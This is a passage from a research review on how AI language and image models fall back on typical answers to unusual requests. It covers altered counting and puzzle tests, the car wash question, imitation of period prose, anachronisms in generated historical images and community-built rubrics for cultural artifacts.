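A probe on the output of the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, was about 95% accurate, yet the complete model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Most of the information was still available in the last layer, just before the model produced its answer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the vision encoder detects.

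This conclusion is tentative, partly because a probe trained on thousands of labelled pictures can find information that the model never learned to use. The five-legged pictures had also been edited an extra time, so the animal probe may have picked up traces of the edit as well as the leg. The model was right only 65.5% of the time about the rectangles, which people don't expect to come in fours, so part of its problem was counting. LLaVA-OneVision-S is also far smaller than the five models in the main test, whose internals the researchers could not examine.

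*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, found a smaller effect of the same kind. It used 554 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair altered to show an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Choosing from four answers, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the errors on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered pictures were not much harder to see. Models had more trouble with missing parts than with added ones, and gave the usual count for about two thirds of the animals and objects with missing parts.

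Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to get the models to use what they could see. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had been digitally altered. Letting four of the models reason first added 3.8 points. The researchers also increased the weight that 14 open models gave to the relevant part of the picture, without adding any information. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points, although they had chosen the best of 12 settings for each model.

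These gains support the view that some of the evidence was present but had too little influence. But they are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people, so most of the failures remain unexplained. Better methods might recover more, or the models might lack more of the necessary information than the probe results suggest.

These studies favour the strong-prior explanation for models that read pictures, but it may not apply equally to models that generate them, because the picture is the input in one task and the output in the other. The five-legged animals came from an image model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added legs when asked to edit an existing picture. But when Vo and colleagues asked the same model for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

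### Restating a condition and then ignoring it

The text that some models write while reasoning toward an answer offers another kind of evidence, because it can show a tester whether the model registered an unusual condition. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that look like famous ones but have different, often trivial, solutions.

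One puzzle resembles the Fibonacci puzzle, in which pairs of rabbits breed every month, but the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual growing sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

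A wrong answer might mean only that the model misread the question. Jang and colleagues therefore had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judge whether the attempt reflected the altered condition. They then calculated accuracy among those attempts alone:

score = correct answers that reflected the condition / all attempts that reflected the condition

The table compares scores for four models with their reasoning turned off and on.

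| Model | Altered competition problems, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Altered puzzles, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1 | 33.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.2 | 24.1 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 | 50.5 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 65.9 |

The problem is clearest in Qwen3 32B. With reasoning on, 96% of its attempts at the puzzles reflected the altered condition, compared with 84% with reasoning off. But among those attempts, it reached the right answer about half as often with reasoning on as with reasoning off. It scored 75.4 on the original versions of the competition problems.

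The score doesn't measure how many wrong answers were answers to the familiar problem. Jang and colleagues come closer to measuring this by comparing each paragraph of reasoning with two worked solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered version. Accuracy fell sharply when more than about 40% of the paragraphs were more similar to the original solution than to the altered one.

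Treating an odd condition as a typing error can be helpful, as with "owl" and "own", but the habit persists when the user denies having made a mistake. Jang and colleagues added a note that the problem contained no errors, and the best version of it raised Qwen3 32B's score on the altered competition problems from 33.3 to 45.3. Cutting its reasoning short raised the score further, to 53.7, but reduced its score on the original problems from 75.4 to 31.1. (Vo and colleagues saw something similar when they showed OpenAI's o4-mini a labelled picture of a five-legged animal as an example. The model sometimes doubted the label.)

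These results favour the strong-prior explanation over rarity. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the model has restated the condition and the altered puzzle is usually easier than the original. The results also suggest that post-training can strengthen a model's tendency to give familiar answers, even without human raters. Developers typically train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, and a model could learn from this that problems resembling a famous one have the famous solution. Jang and colleagues did not isolate which part of the training was responsible, and the Gemini model hardly changed on the puzzles. All of their models date from 2025 or earlier.

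### Instructions against the model's habits

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, tests whether models can go against habits that its creators trace to example answers written for post-training. The writers of these answers usually follow the same conventions, such as tidy formatting, commented code and correct facts. The benchmark's 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for the opposite. One type asks for advice from several angles but forbids bullet points, lists and paragraph breaks. Others ask for code without comments, text with deliberate flaws or wrong answers to simple questions.

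Forbidding bullet points is a useful test because any current language model can write a paragraph without them, and a failure is unlikely to be due to the rarity of such paragraphs. If the model still uses bullet points, it has replaced the requested format with its usual one.

On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did much worse. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 235B scored 40.3%, while the version trained to reason scored 54.2%. For the smaller Qwen3 30B, the corresponding scores were 30.4% and 49.2%. Results also varied greatly by type of instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed 72% of the requests for code without comments but none of the requests for deliberately wrong answers.

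Reasoning therefore helped Qwen3 models here but hurt them on the altered problems. This may be because reasoning lets a model check its draft against an instruction such as "no bullet points", but gives it more chances to return to the solution it knows when a user changes one condition in a famous problem. *Inverse IFEval* itself contains some tentative evidence for this. On items that require the model to correct a faulty question, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 5.9%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 34.8%.

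The benchmark only partly fits the view that post-training favours typical answers. Its questions are based on habits seen in example answers, not on raters' preferences. It was also not run on pretrained models, which may have some of the same habits. Other things models learn in post-training may cause some of the failures. For example, a model that refuses to give a wrong answer may be following a rule about honesty.

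### A condition the user did not state

In all the tests so far, the decisive detail was in the request or the picture, but the car wash question, which spread on social media in February 2026, leaves it out. The user says they want to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They don't mention that the car has to be there, because any person would take that for granted. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

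Walking is the typical answer to a question about a distance of 50 metres. To find out what part the car played in the decision, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured each answer:

s(distance) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive value favours walking. The comparison is the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. The coffee-shop curve should therefore start high and fall with distance. The car-wash curve should be roughly flat and below zero at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash.

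No model had a flat curve. In all seven, the curve for the car wash had almost the same falling shape as the one for the coffee shop (the correlations were 0.80 to 0.97), but was lower by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee shop, distance) + δ

The average shift, δ, ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across the models. Because s is the logarithm of the odds of walking, a shift of −2.0 divides those odds by about 7, and a shift of −10.1 divides them by about 24,000. Even so, six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

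This has the same form as the odds calculation for a strong prior, with the short distance favouring one answer and the purpose of the trip favouring the other. The models took the car into account, but they weighed it against the distance when it should have determined the answer by itself.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that chose to drive, but its curve also fell with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away (s = 0.9), so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to keep the curve below zero. The model would have appeared to understand the requirement if the test had included only the original question.

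Li and colleagues built a set of 100 paired scenarios to expose such cases. Each pair differs by a small edit that removes the hidden requirement, such as changing a couch to a lamp in a question about moving it. They scored ten models by how much the edit changed their choice:

selectivity = P(cautious choice when needed) − P(cautious choice when not needed)

GPT-5.4 made the cautious choice, such as driving, in 92% of cases where the requirement applied, but also in 31% where it did not, for a selectivity of 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in every case where the requirement applied, but was cautious in 18% of cases where it did not, compared with about 10% for the people who validated the scenarios. A model can therefore answer "drive" correctly just because it tends to be cautious. Models did worst when an object had to be present, as in the car wash question, choosing correctly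 in 73% of those cases compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of requirement.

A related test examines whether models that give bad advice have the knowledge to avoid it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds the flaw with numbers that prompt calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected questions that had made a model fail, so this figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

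In some responses, the model pointed out the flaw and then provided the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the physical fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, and the researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That is convincing for these cases, but it follows partly from choosing responses in which the models had already noticed the flaw. It provides little evidence about the many responses that never mentioned it. Models also notice flaws without acting on them outside practical advice. For example, they can recognise that their own imitations of period prose are weak.

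The car wash results suggest that a strong default, rather than missing knowledge, causes the errors, because the relevant facts are common and do affect the models' choices. The remedy is also simpler than in the clock study, where the user had already stated the time. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 16 percentage points more often than when they added an irrelevant clause of similar length. Models that seldom missed the requirement gained less.

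## Requests for a particular time in history

Someone who asks for something from a particular year, such as a magazine article from 1871, wants words, facts and attitudes that fit that year, but could not list them all. Older models usually failed by writing as people do now. The best models of 2026 seldom make that mistake in prose, but many of their remaining errors look more like caricatures of the period than like modern writing.

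### Continuing a book from 1913

In a 2025 study of anachronism, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of publication and asked it to continue in the same style. Because people are not good at dating short passages, the researchers trained a small language model on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate the dates. This model dated most of the books' real continuations to the early twentieth century, but its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first.

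One of the paragraphs ended by introducing the subject of cold light in instantaneous photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized" how images were captured, then moved on to wildlife photography. The researchers gave the same paragraph to GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its text made less sense overall, but it was about collodion, gelatine plates and exposures of under a second.

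The researchers calculated how far the estimated dates of each model's continuations diverged from those of the real continuations, with 0 meaning that the two sets of dates had identical distributions. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after one example of period prose and 0.350 after 20, so the extra examples did not help.

Fine-tuning did help. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the model, scored 0.002 after training on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations. The date judge could no longer distinguish the fine-tuned model's prose from real continuations, but the judge was trained only to estimate dates and probably relied on coarse features of style.

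The researchers therefore set experts a harder test, with 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. In one, Alsace is part of Germany. Another, from 1913, describes sunrise on the moon in rich colours, since nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question that each passage could answer and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of these question-and-passage pairs. For each of the remaining questions, an expert saw the real passage beside answers from three models and tried to pick the real one.

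| Source of the passage | How often experts picked it as real |
|---|---|
| A book from 1905 to 1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

Experts guessing at random would have chosen each source 25% of the time. The tuned model fooled the experts fairly often, but they still preferred the real passage by almost two to one. The models the researchers had only prompted were much easier to spot. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of their answers included a disclaimer, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. Books of the period contain few such remarks, so the disclaimers more likely come from training the models to be careful assistants.

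### How Chronologic scores an answer

These models date from 2024. The best evidence on newer ones is *Chronologic*, from September 2026, which has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. The texts include diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels, and some come from Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors so that models would be less likely to have memorized the answers. As a check, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to supply them, and none of the 240 answers was right.

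Of the questions, 359 ask for a missing phrase or sentence, and 273 ask for a short piece of writing, such as a paragraph on a given subject or a line for a character in a novel. The other 234 test knowledge and inference. A writer of the time could not have answered some of these. For example, one question asks the writer of a 1924 radio handbook about the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna. Ferrite rods did not appear until the 1940s, so the right answer is that there is not enough information.

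Every question comes with a description of its context. One question is about how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the start of Western education in India. The correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves before Macaulay took up the subject. A British government report from 1882 credits Macaulay. The report is a genuine period text, but it is a wrong answer here because it doesn't reflect Basu's point of view.

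An answer to such a question can be partly right, so the researchers score it by comparing it with other answers. Each question has one or more authentic answers and three to seven wrong ones, which come from other period texts, language models or the researchers themselves. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, sees two answers at a time and chooses the one that better fits the context. From all its choices, the researchers estimate a strength for each answer, using the standard model of preferences described earlier, with strengths in place of rewards. They then compare a new answer with the same set, estimate its strength and turn the gap into a score:

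score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × gap)))

The gap is the strength of the new answer minus the average strength of the authentic ones. The researchers set *a* to about 2.2, so an answer as strong as the average authentic one scores 0.9, or 90 out of 100.

One question asks what an American army engineer would have said in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace the large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. The two authentic answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. GPT-4o's answer has a strength of −1.65, about 4.5 below their average, which gives it a score of 0.16. The judge gave no reasons, but GPT-4o had suggested that both kinds of gun would coexist until rifled guns improved, which is easier to say if one knows what happened later. A newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplied one of the wrong answers for this question and made the same mistake more openly by calling rifled guns destined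 to win.

Six people checked the scoring by choosing between pairs of answers to 90 of the questions. They agreed with the scores 69% of the time and with one another 67% of the time. A difference of about 11 points between two models' average scores is statistically significant.

### From the wrong century to pastiche

The table shows results for the questions that ask for a piece of writing, and two measures of style. For the date match, a model trained to estimate dates compares the answers with real passages of the same period and length. A model scores 100 if its answers are as close to their target dates as real passages are. The human score works the same way, but uses a detector trained to distinguish real period prose from imitations by language models. The average error is positive when the prose seems too modern.

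| Model | Writing | Date match | Average error in years | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 19.6 | +79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 | +27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | +6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | +4.0 | 23.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.8 | +6.6 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 76.7 | +14.9 | 27.4 |

Claude models are missing because they acted as judges.

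GPT-4o's prose seemed 79 years too modern on average, a clear case of substitution. GPT-6 Astra's was off by only four years, and its date match was almost perfect. The writing score rose by 46 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. Underwood and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be responsible, but GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, had already gained 18 of those points. The scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are too close together to show further progress.

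The best models score just over 70, almost 20 points below authentic answers. The researchers read the models' answers and found that they tended to exaggerate the ways old prose differs from modern manners. The surplus thees and thous mentioned earlier appeared in dialogue for novels, and the piety appeared in female characters.

This is a reader's impression, and nobody has counted how often it happens. The date measure gives it little support. If the models overdid the archaism everywhere, their prose should seem too old, but for every model except GPT-5.4 it seems slightly too new. The models may exaggerate only in dialogue, or in attitudes that a date estimate doesn't pick up.

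The human score shows whether a detector can recognise the prose as machine-written, for whatever reason, so it doesn't measure caricature either. The researchers advise against giving it much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily. GPT-6 Astra's score of 23.7 does not mean that 24% of its answers passed as human.

Some individual answers went wrong in other ways. One model was asked for a 1903 account of the soul after death from *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious periodical. It began by explaining what happens "according to Theosophical doctrine", as an encyclopedia would, whereas a believer writing for other believers stated the doctrine as fact.

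In another case, a model wrote a sentence about sleeves for an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. The sleeves are close at the shoulder and wider at the elbow, with a lace frill at the wrist, and give "a light and graceful effect". A real magazine of the time described a dress of blue piqué with white linen braid and pearl buttons, worn over a blouse of white nainsook, a fine cotton, but didn't comment on the effect. Claude Opus 5 identified the imitation and pointed out that it names no fabric or type of sleeve. It also described the garment as an average of two decades. The imitation describes a typical old-fashioned sleeve instead of a particular one. It isn't especially archaic, so the error is closer to substitution than to caricature, but the substitute is an unspecific past rather than the present.

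In one experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same but shuffled the descriptions of their contexts, so that GPT-5.4 might answer a question about theosophy as though it came from an engineering textbook. Its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores on the other two kinds of question fell by six or seven points, so the model does use the description. But with the wrong description it still earned four fifths of its usual score and did better than GPT-4.1 with the right one. Much of a good score evidently depends on clues in the question or on writing that would suit many old texts.

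The researchers also tested whether models could recognise their own failures. They showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5, each paired with an authentic answer. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that they have knowledge they don't use when they write, but it is unclear how much of it is historical, since a model may simply notice which passage sounds like a language model.

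### Models that have read only old text

One way to keep modern habits out of a model is to train it without modern text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model of the same design on text from the web.

When a model's developers release its weights, researchers can measure the probability it assigns to a given text. *Chronologic* uses these probabilities to test models without asking them to write anything. It counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to an authentic answer than to any of the wrong ones. The table gives these counts as percentages. In this table, the writing column covers only the 158 questions that set a subject or form and excludes the lines for characters.

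| Model | Missing phrases and sentences | Writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Its twin, trained on the web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, pretrained only | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 119 old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie came first in every column. On the first two kinds of question, the Qwen models sometimes did worse than chance, so they must have systematically preferred wrong answers. Underwood and colleagues think this happened because the models assigned higher probability to modern-sounding answers than to authentic ones. Some of the wrong answers were written by language models, which may have made them especially likely to be chosen.

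This is the clearest evidence in the historical tests that a prior can outweigh the request. The models were given a description of the period but still assigned the modern sentence a higher probability. Talkie and its twin have the same design, so the comparison between them also shows that the pretraining data matters.

Talkie is much less impressive when it has to write. The version trained for conversation scored 32.9 on the writing questions, higher than GPT-4o but less than half of GPT-5.6's score. It scored only 6.3 on filling in missing phrases, apparently because it had trouble following the instructions. Its date match of 87.7 was also lower than that of the best modern models, and its prose seemed about 13 years too recent.

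A model trained on a century or more of text is not tied to a particular year, such as 1850 or 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) reports asking Talkie, a model trained without modern text, 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. In one answer, Talkie gave James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Removing modern text changes the model's default, but a user who wants a specific decade still has to steer it away from that default.

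Part of that default seems to come from post-training. Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, rather than modern examples, to teach Talkie to answer requests. Breen thinks this explains why Talkie converses as if in a late Victorian parlour, even though the pretrained model knows about the 1920s. Levine and colleagues then rewarded answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly for following instructions. After this stage, a smaller version of Talkie answered in numbered lists, like a modern web article.

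The model had hardly any modern text to learn this habit from, although the filtering was imperfect and the small version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The lists are therefore good evidence that rewards can give a model a modern habit that pretraining did not. The judge was a language model, so the lists do not show what human raters would have rewarded.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep such habits out by restricting the words in their example answers. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they accepted an example answer only if all its words came from a single old passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". They argue that asking a modern model to write old-fashioned examples would not be enough, because its wording would still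 be modern even if it mentioned no modern facts.

Training a model on old text makes it less capable. Before post-training, TypewriterLM answered 43% of the questions correctly on an easy science test. Talkie answered 56% correctly, and Qwen3 4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, answered 77%. Old text is scarce, and scanning errors spoil much of it. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people.

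Readers can also mistake real historical prose for machine writing. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked two humanities scholars to tell machine-written passages from real ones. Each scholar judged about 40% of the real Victorian excerpts to be machine-written, though two readers are too few for a reliable figure.

### Engravings with headphones

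The largest study of generated pictures is *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025), which used three open models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, to make 30,000 images. Each prompt named one of 100 ordinary activities and one of ten periods, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century", and each model generated ten images for every combination. A classifier sorted the images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, colour photographs and monochrome photographs.

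The table gives the most common style for some periods and its share of the images. For the last column, the researchers asked SDXL for photorealistic pictures and discouraged monochrome.

| Period | FLUX.1 Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% | Engraving, 83% |
| 18th century | Painting, 84% | Painting, 79% | Engraving, 89% | Engraving, 80% |
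| 19th century | Painting, 58% | Painting, 64% | Engraving, 61% | Engraving, 51% |
| 21st century | Photograph, 84% | Photograph, 94% | Illustration, 83% | Illustration, 90% |
| 1910s | Monochrome, 75% | Monochrome, 82% | Monochrome, 73% | Painting, 78% |
| 1930s | Monochrome, 77% | Monochrome, 79% | Monochrome, 73% | Painting, 51% |
| 1990s | Photograph, 95% | Photograph, 96% | Illustration, 50% | Illustration, 56% |

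The original prompts didn't ask for any style, so engravings were SDXL's default for the seventeenth century. The last column shows a substitution, because the prompt asked for something that looked like a photograph and SDXL still produced engravings in 83% of cases. Photographs did not become its most common style in any of the ten periods. The classifier was trained on a collection of art, so it may have mistaken some glossy but realistic pictures for illustrations or paintings, though it is less likely to have mistaken them for engravings.

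A language model listed anachronistic objects that might appear for each prompt, and three vision models then voted on whether each object was in the picture. This method found at least one anachronism in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the nineteenth century and in 25% of its images of the 1930s. The other two image generators did better. The anachronisms included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s.

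Modern clothing was the most common anachronism, though it appeared only sporadically. Audio devices and ironing equipment were rarer overall, but they almost always appeared when the language model listed them for a prompt. Image generators seem to add the modern equipment usually associated with an activity, so a person listening to music gets headphones whatever the century. The percentages are approximate because the vision models agreed with a majority of human viewers only 75% of the time. They also cover only objects that the language model listed.

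The same few words about the period thus strongly affected a picture's style but only weakly affected the objects in it. A model could exaggerate the period's best-known look and still substitute a modern object in the same image. This is probably because of the training data. There are no photographs from the seventeenth century, so almost every picture captioned with that date is a painting or a print, whereas pictures of people listening to music are mostly modern. A photorealistic scene from 1650, like a clock showing 2:35, is a rare combination that conflicts with a very common one.

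*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) used human judges and found similar weaknesses in slightly different models. It tested five open models on requests that included a date, a season or an age, such as a map of Europe in 1938 or the Berlin Wall on a day in 1983. No model got the time right in more than 75% of its images in any of the five categories. Accuracy was as low as 15% for historical maps, which can look suitably old and still show the wrong borders.

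The opposite problem appears when users ask for an old style by name. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (Asperti, George and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 models imitate paintings of the past five centuries. The main flaw was too much detail, with a sharpness and precision unlike the originals. Non-expert viewers took even the best models' images for human work less than 30% of the time. The result resembles the one for prose, where the models matched the right decade but kept a recognisable style of their own.

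### Newer image models

None of these studies covers the leading image models of late 2026. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 1,000 prompts designed with professional artists. GPT Image 2 scored highest, with 65.2 out of 100 for English prompts. That score combines visual quality, aesthetics, creativity and fidelity to the real world, so a model could improve it without getting better at history. The models differed most in creativity and real-world fidelity, which suggests that some still have gaps in their knowledge of the world.

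*ToolArtist* (2026), which presents an image generator that can use tools, gives one example of a request for a particular time. The prompt describes a working woman walking home through the fog in Whitechapel, in the East End of London, in November 1889. *ToolArtist*'s picture had six of the ten details on the scoring checklist, and those of two competing systems had three each.

The six were cobblestones, a patched dark dress, brick housing, cast-iron gas lamps, coal smoke and sooty walls. The other four on the list were street trades, police patrols, signs of how the street was cleaned, and faded curtains. The picture contained the features that almost anyone associates with Victorian London and lacked several less familiar ones, even though the prompt's mention of fear after the Jack the Ripper murders might have suggested the police. One picture chosen by a system's own developers can't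 establish a pattern, but it does show that a stereotype can score fairly well on a checklist, since cobblestones and gaslight belong to both the stereotype and the real street.

Automatic judges may also miss historical errors. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests vision models on pictures with and without anachronisms. The models recognised objects about equally well in both, but were much worse at relating them to the historical setting when the picture contained an anachronism. A vision model used as a judge could therefore recognise headphones in a historical scene without marking them as an error.

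### Which explanation fits

The rarity of old prose in training data explains little of why models write period prose in a modern style. The best evidence is a fine-tuning experiment in which Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers from old books. Its date match rose from 65.8 to 98.9, and its human score from 11.9 to 88.4. A model can't learn how people wrote across a hundred years from 340 examples, so GPT-4.1 must have learned most of it before the fine-tuning.

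The same training raised its writing score by only ten points, to 53.8, and lowered its score for missing phrases from 65.6 to 38.9. Writing in the style of 1871 and producing content that fits 1871 are separate abilities, and a small amount of fine-tuning mainly affects the first. Some of what is still missing could be rare knowledge, such as what a particular trade, church or magazine took for granted. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 on the knowledge and inference questions, so it is unlikely to be ignorant of the period in general, but many of those questions can be answered from reference books and textbooks.

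It is harder to say how much post-training contributes. It cannot be the only cause of the modern default, because Qwen 3.5 and Talkie's twin preferred the wrong answers after pretraining alone. The disclaimers about 1914 and Talkie's numbered lists show that post-training can add modern habits. The detector that gave the low human scores may have learned to recognise machine-written text of any kind, rather than just the style that chat assistants share, because its training examples included imitations written by Talkie. The pretrained version of Talkie, which was not trained as an assistant and was trained on almost no text written after 1930, scored only 32.6, about the same as the version trained for conversation.

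A strong prior therefore best explains the older models' errors, and newer models have largely overcome it for dates. Caricature needs a slightly different explanation. A model asked to avoid modern English may favour the features that most clearly distinguish the older language, such as "thou", and use them more often than people did at the time. This would be a side effect of following the request more strongly, much as strong guidance exaggerates a prompt's effect on a picture. Nobody has tested this idea on period prose. One could test it by asking the same model for a letter from 1862 with and without a reminder to avoid modern language, and counting the thees and thous in each.

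## Requests from particular cultures, dialects and subcultures

A picture of something that mainly matters to one community is harder to check than an imitation of an 1862 letter, which a historian can compare with surviving letters. The people who could spot a mistake in the picture often have no part in writing the prompt, rating the output or designing the test. An outsider may find the picture convincing even though a member of the community can see that it shows a different object.

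### A racing boat from Kerala

The Chundan Vallam, or snake boat, is a long, narrow boat raced at festivals in Kerala, south India. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 3 for "a photo of a Chundan Vallam" and got South Asian homes, people and food. The model seems to have linked the name to South Asia but not to a boat.

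DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image model, did better because it automatically expands short prompts. Its expanded prompt described a slender boat of dark wood with a rising, pointed bow, floating on Kerala's backwaters. When the researchers gave this description to Stable Diffusion 3, it drew boats on a river. Stable Diffusion 3 could therefore draw roughly the right kind of boat, but did not strongly link the name to it. Some image models similarly fail to link "2:35" to the positions of a clock's hands.

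The expanded prompt also mentioned intricate carvings, but people from Kerala told the researchers that the bow should be plain. When a model adds details to a user's prompt, it can add a stereotype, and a user who has never seen a snake boat has no reason to delete it.

### Rubrics made with community members

Johnson and colleagues ran online workshops with 27 people to find out what a faithful picture would need. Eight were from Kerala, nine were from neighbouring Tamil Nadu, and ten were blind or partially sighted people in the UK. Participants discussed whether particular pictures could represent each of six objects to the public, then listed what a good picture of each object must show. Blind participants worked from written descriptions, with a sighted partner of their choice.

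The researchers turned these comments into a rubric of five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object. The boat's rubric includes criteria for its shape, how the rowers sit and what they wear. Participants in all three groups cared about whether the object would work and whether someone could mistake it for something better known. Blind participants, for example, objected to guide canes that looked like walking sticks, because the people who use walking sticks are mostly sighted.

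That second concern is very close to substitution. The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five models, and the leader of the relevant workshops scored them. Because the rubrics already named the likely alternatives, the results give a rough count of substitutions.

| Object | Things it should not resemble | Pictures that did | Pictures that met every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
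| Mridangam, a two-headed drum | Other drums, such as the tabla | 70% | 10% |
| Chundan Vallam | Other boats, such as houseboats and Chinese dragon boats | 62% | 0% |
| Kasavu saree, white with a gold border | Tablecloths, curtains and another garment | 40% | 12% |
| Braille notetaker, an electronic device | Calculators with a screen | 24% | 8% |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | Other board games | 14% | 18% |
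| Guide cane | Wooden walking sticks | 0% | 40% |

None of the canes was a wooden walking stick, but 42% had a walking stick's curved handle. The newest of the five models, GPT Image-1 from 2025, did best, with nine acceptable canes out of ten and eight acceptable Pallanguzhi boards, but no acceptable boats. In the drum images, the other models nearly always left out the black disc in the middle of the drumhead, while GPT Image-1 mostly went wrong by decorating a drum that should be plain, which is closer to caricature.

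The score of zero for the boats reflects strict scoring, in which a picture fails if it misses a single criterion. A picture with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would pass only 35% of the time. Most of the boat pictures got the paddles and seating right or showed no rowers, but only one in 50 had the right stern. Workshop participants accepted four of the 16 boats they saw by majority vote, counting those that needed improvement, while only one passed under the rubric.

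Across all six objects, the rubrics matched the participants' majority view on more than 80% of the workshop pictures. This is a weak test, since the researchers had built the rubrics from those same discussions. They also had a second researcher, who had not met the participants, apply each rubric to the new pictures. The two researchers gave the same verdict on at least 88% of pictures for five of the objects, but on only 64% for the cane. Some of what insiders know is evidently lost when it is written down as a short rule. For example, one rubric forbids "heavy embellishments" on the saree. The participants meant extra decoration on the body of the garment, but the second researcher took the rule to exclude any embellishment.

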